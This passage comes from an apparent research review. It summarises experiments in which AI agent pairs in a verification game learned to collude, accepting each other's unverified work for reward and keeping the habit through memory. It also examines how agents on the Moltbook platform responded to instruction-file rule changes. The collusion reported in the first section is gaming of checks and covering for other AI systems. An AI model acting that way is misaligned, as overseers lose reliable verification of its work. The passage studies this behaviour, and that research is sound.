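Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start the collusion, but the agents' memories could keep it going. The models stored the habit in different places. Deleting past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna and reduced it to 45% for Gemini, but had no effect on DeepSeek.

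The size of the unexplained fine may partly explain its weak effect. When both agents had done their work correctly and both accepted, each earned 20 points and paid a fine of 10. If both rejected, each earned nothing. The fine cancelled what an agent gained from its own verdict, but the pair still did better by colluding. A larger fine might have worked without an explanation. For GPT-6-Luna, the message naming the violation made a large difference even though the fine was the same size.

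Replacing one agent did not reliably solve the problem either. After the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected its partner's work, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Gemini pairs with one newcomer colluded within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 for pairs in which both agents were new. Expelling one offender may therefore achieve little if the incentive and the other offender remain.

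Cahyono considers the start of this collusion a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule. The agents had stopped following that rule, but had not become willing to cover up for each other. When he lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents read the complete logs and wrongly accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether they had received the full log. None of their 60 answers contained a lie, although telling the truth lost their partner 10 points.

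Whether collusion persists may also depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, a notice that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, though that test used only five histories. The main results may also overstate persistence, because they include only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes.

### Rule changes on an open platform

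Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, sets rules for agents that belong to many different owners. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied 1.3 million posts from 40 days in early 2026. The platform publishes instruction files, and from early February agents fetched one of them every 30 minutes and worked through it as a checklist. Archived copies showed six changes to the files, so the researchers could compare behaviour before and after each one.

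One change banned promoting cryptocurrency in the platform's main community. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, and they count the ban among the "hard constraints" that worked. But the ban they quote was a sentence in an instruction file, and other posts fell almost as much. Cryptocurrency's share of all posts dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The second row of the table is calculated from these shares.

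| Posts per day in the main community | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 24,055 | 4,167 | −83% |
| All other topics | About 35,300 | About 7,500 | −79% |

Most of the drop therefore reflects fewer posts overall. The share of posts about cryptocurrency did fall to 15.1% later in February, which could mean that agents complied slowly or that some promoters left. It then rose to 53.1% in the week after the host relaxed its advice on following other agents and introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before their posts appeared.

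The largest reported effect has a similar problem. In February the host limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day. Average first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0, but new agents still averaged 3.6 posts, more than the limit allowed, so the host cannot have enforced it strictly on everyone. Their other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4, a much larger drop than a limit of 20 comments would require. Commenting collapsed across the platform a few days after the change, which probably explains much of the decline.

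Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that agents ignored general advice until the host made it a step in the checklist. The files had long included advice to upvote good contributions, but agents rarely did so. After the host added upvoting to the checklist around March 1, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. In the same revision, the host told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. This suggests that a written instruction can change behaviour on a large scale, but the host changed several instructions at once, and the data cover only the first few days afterwards.
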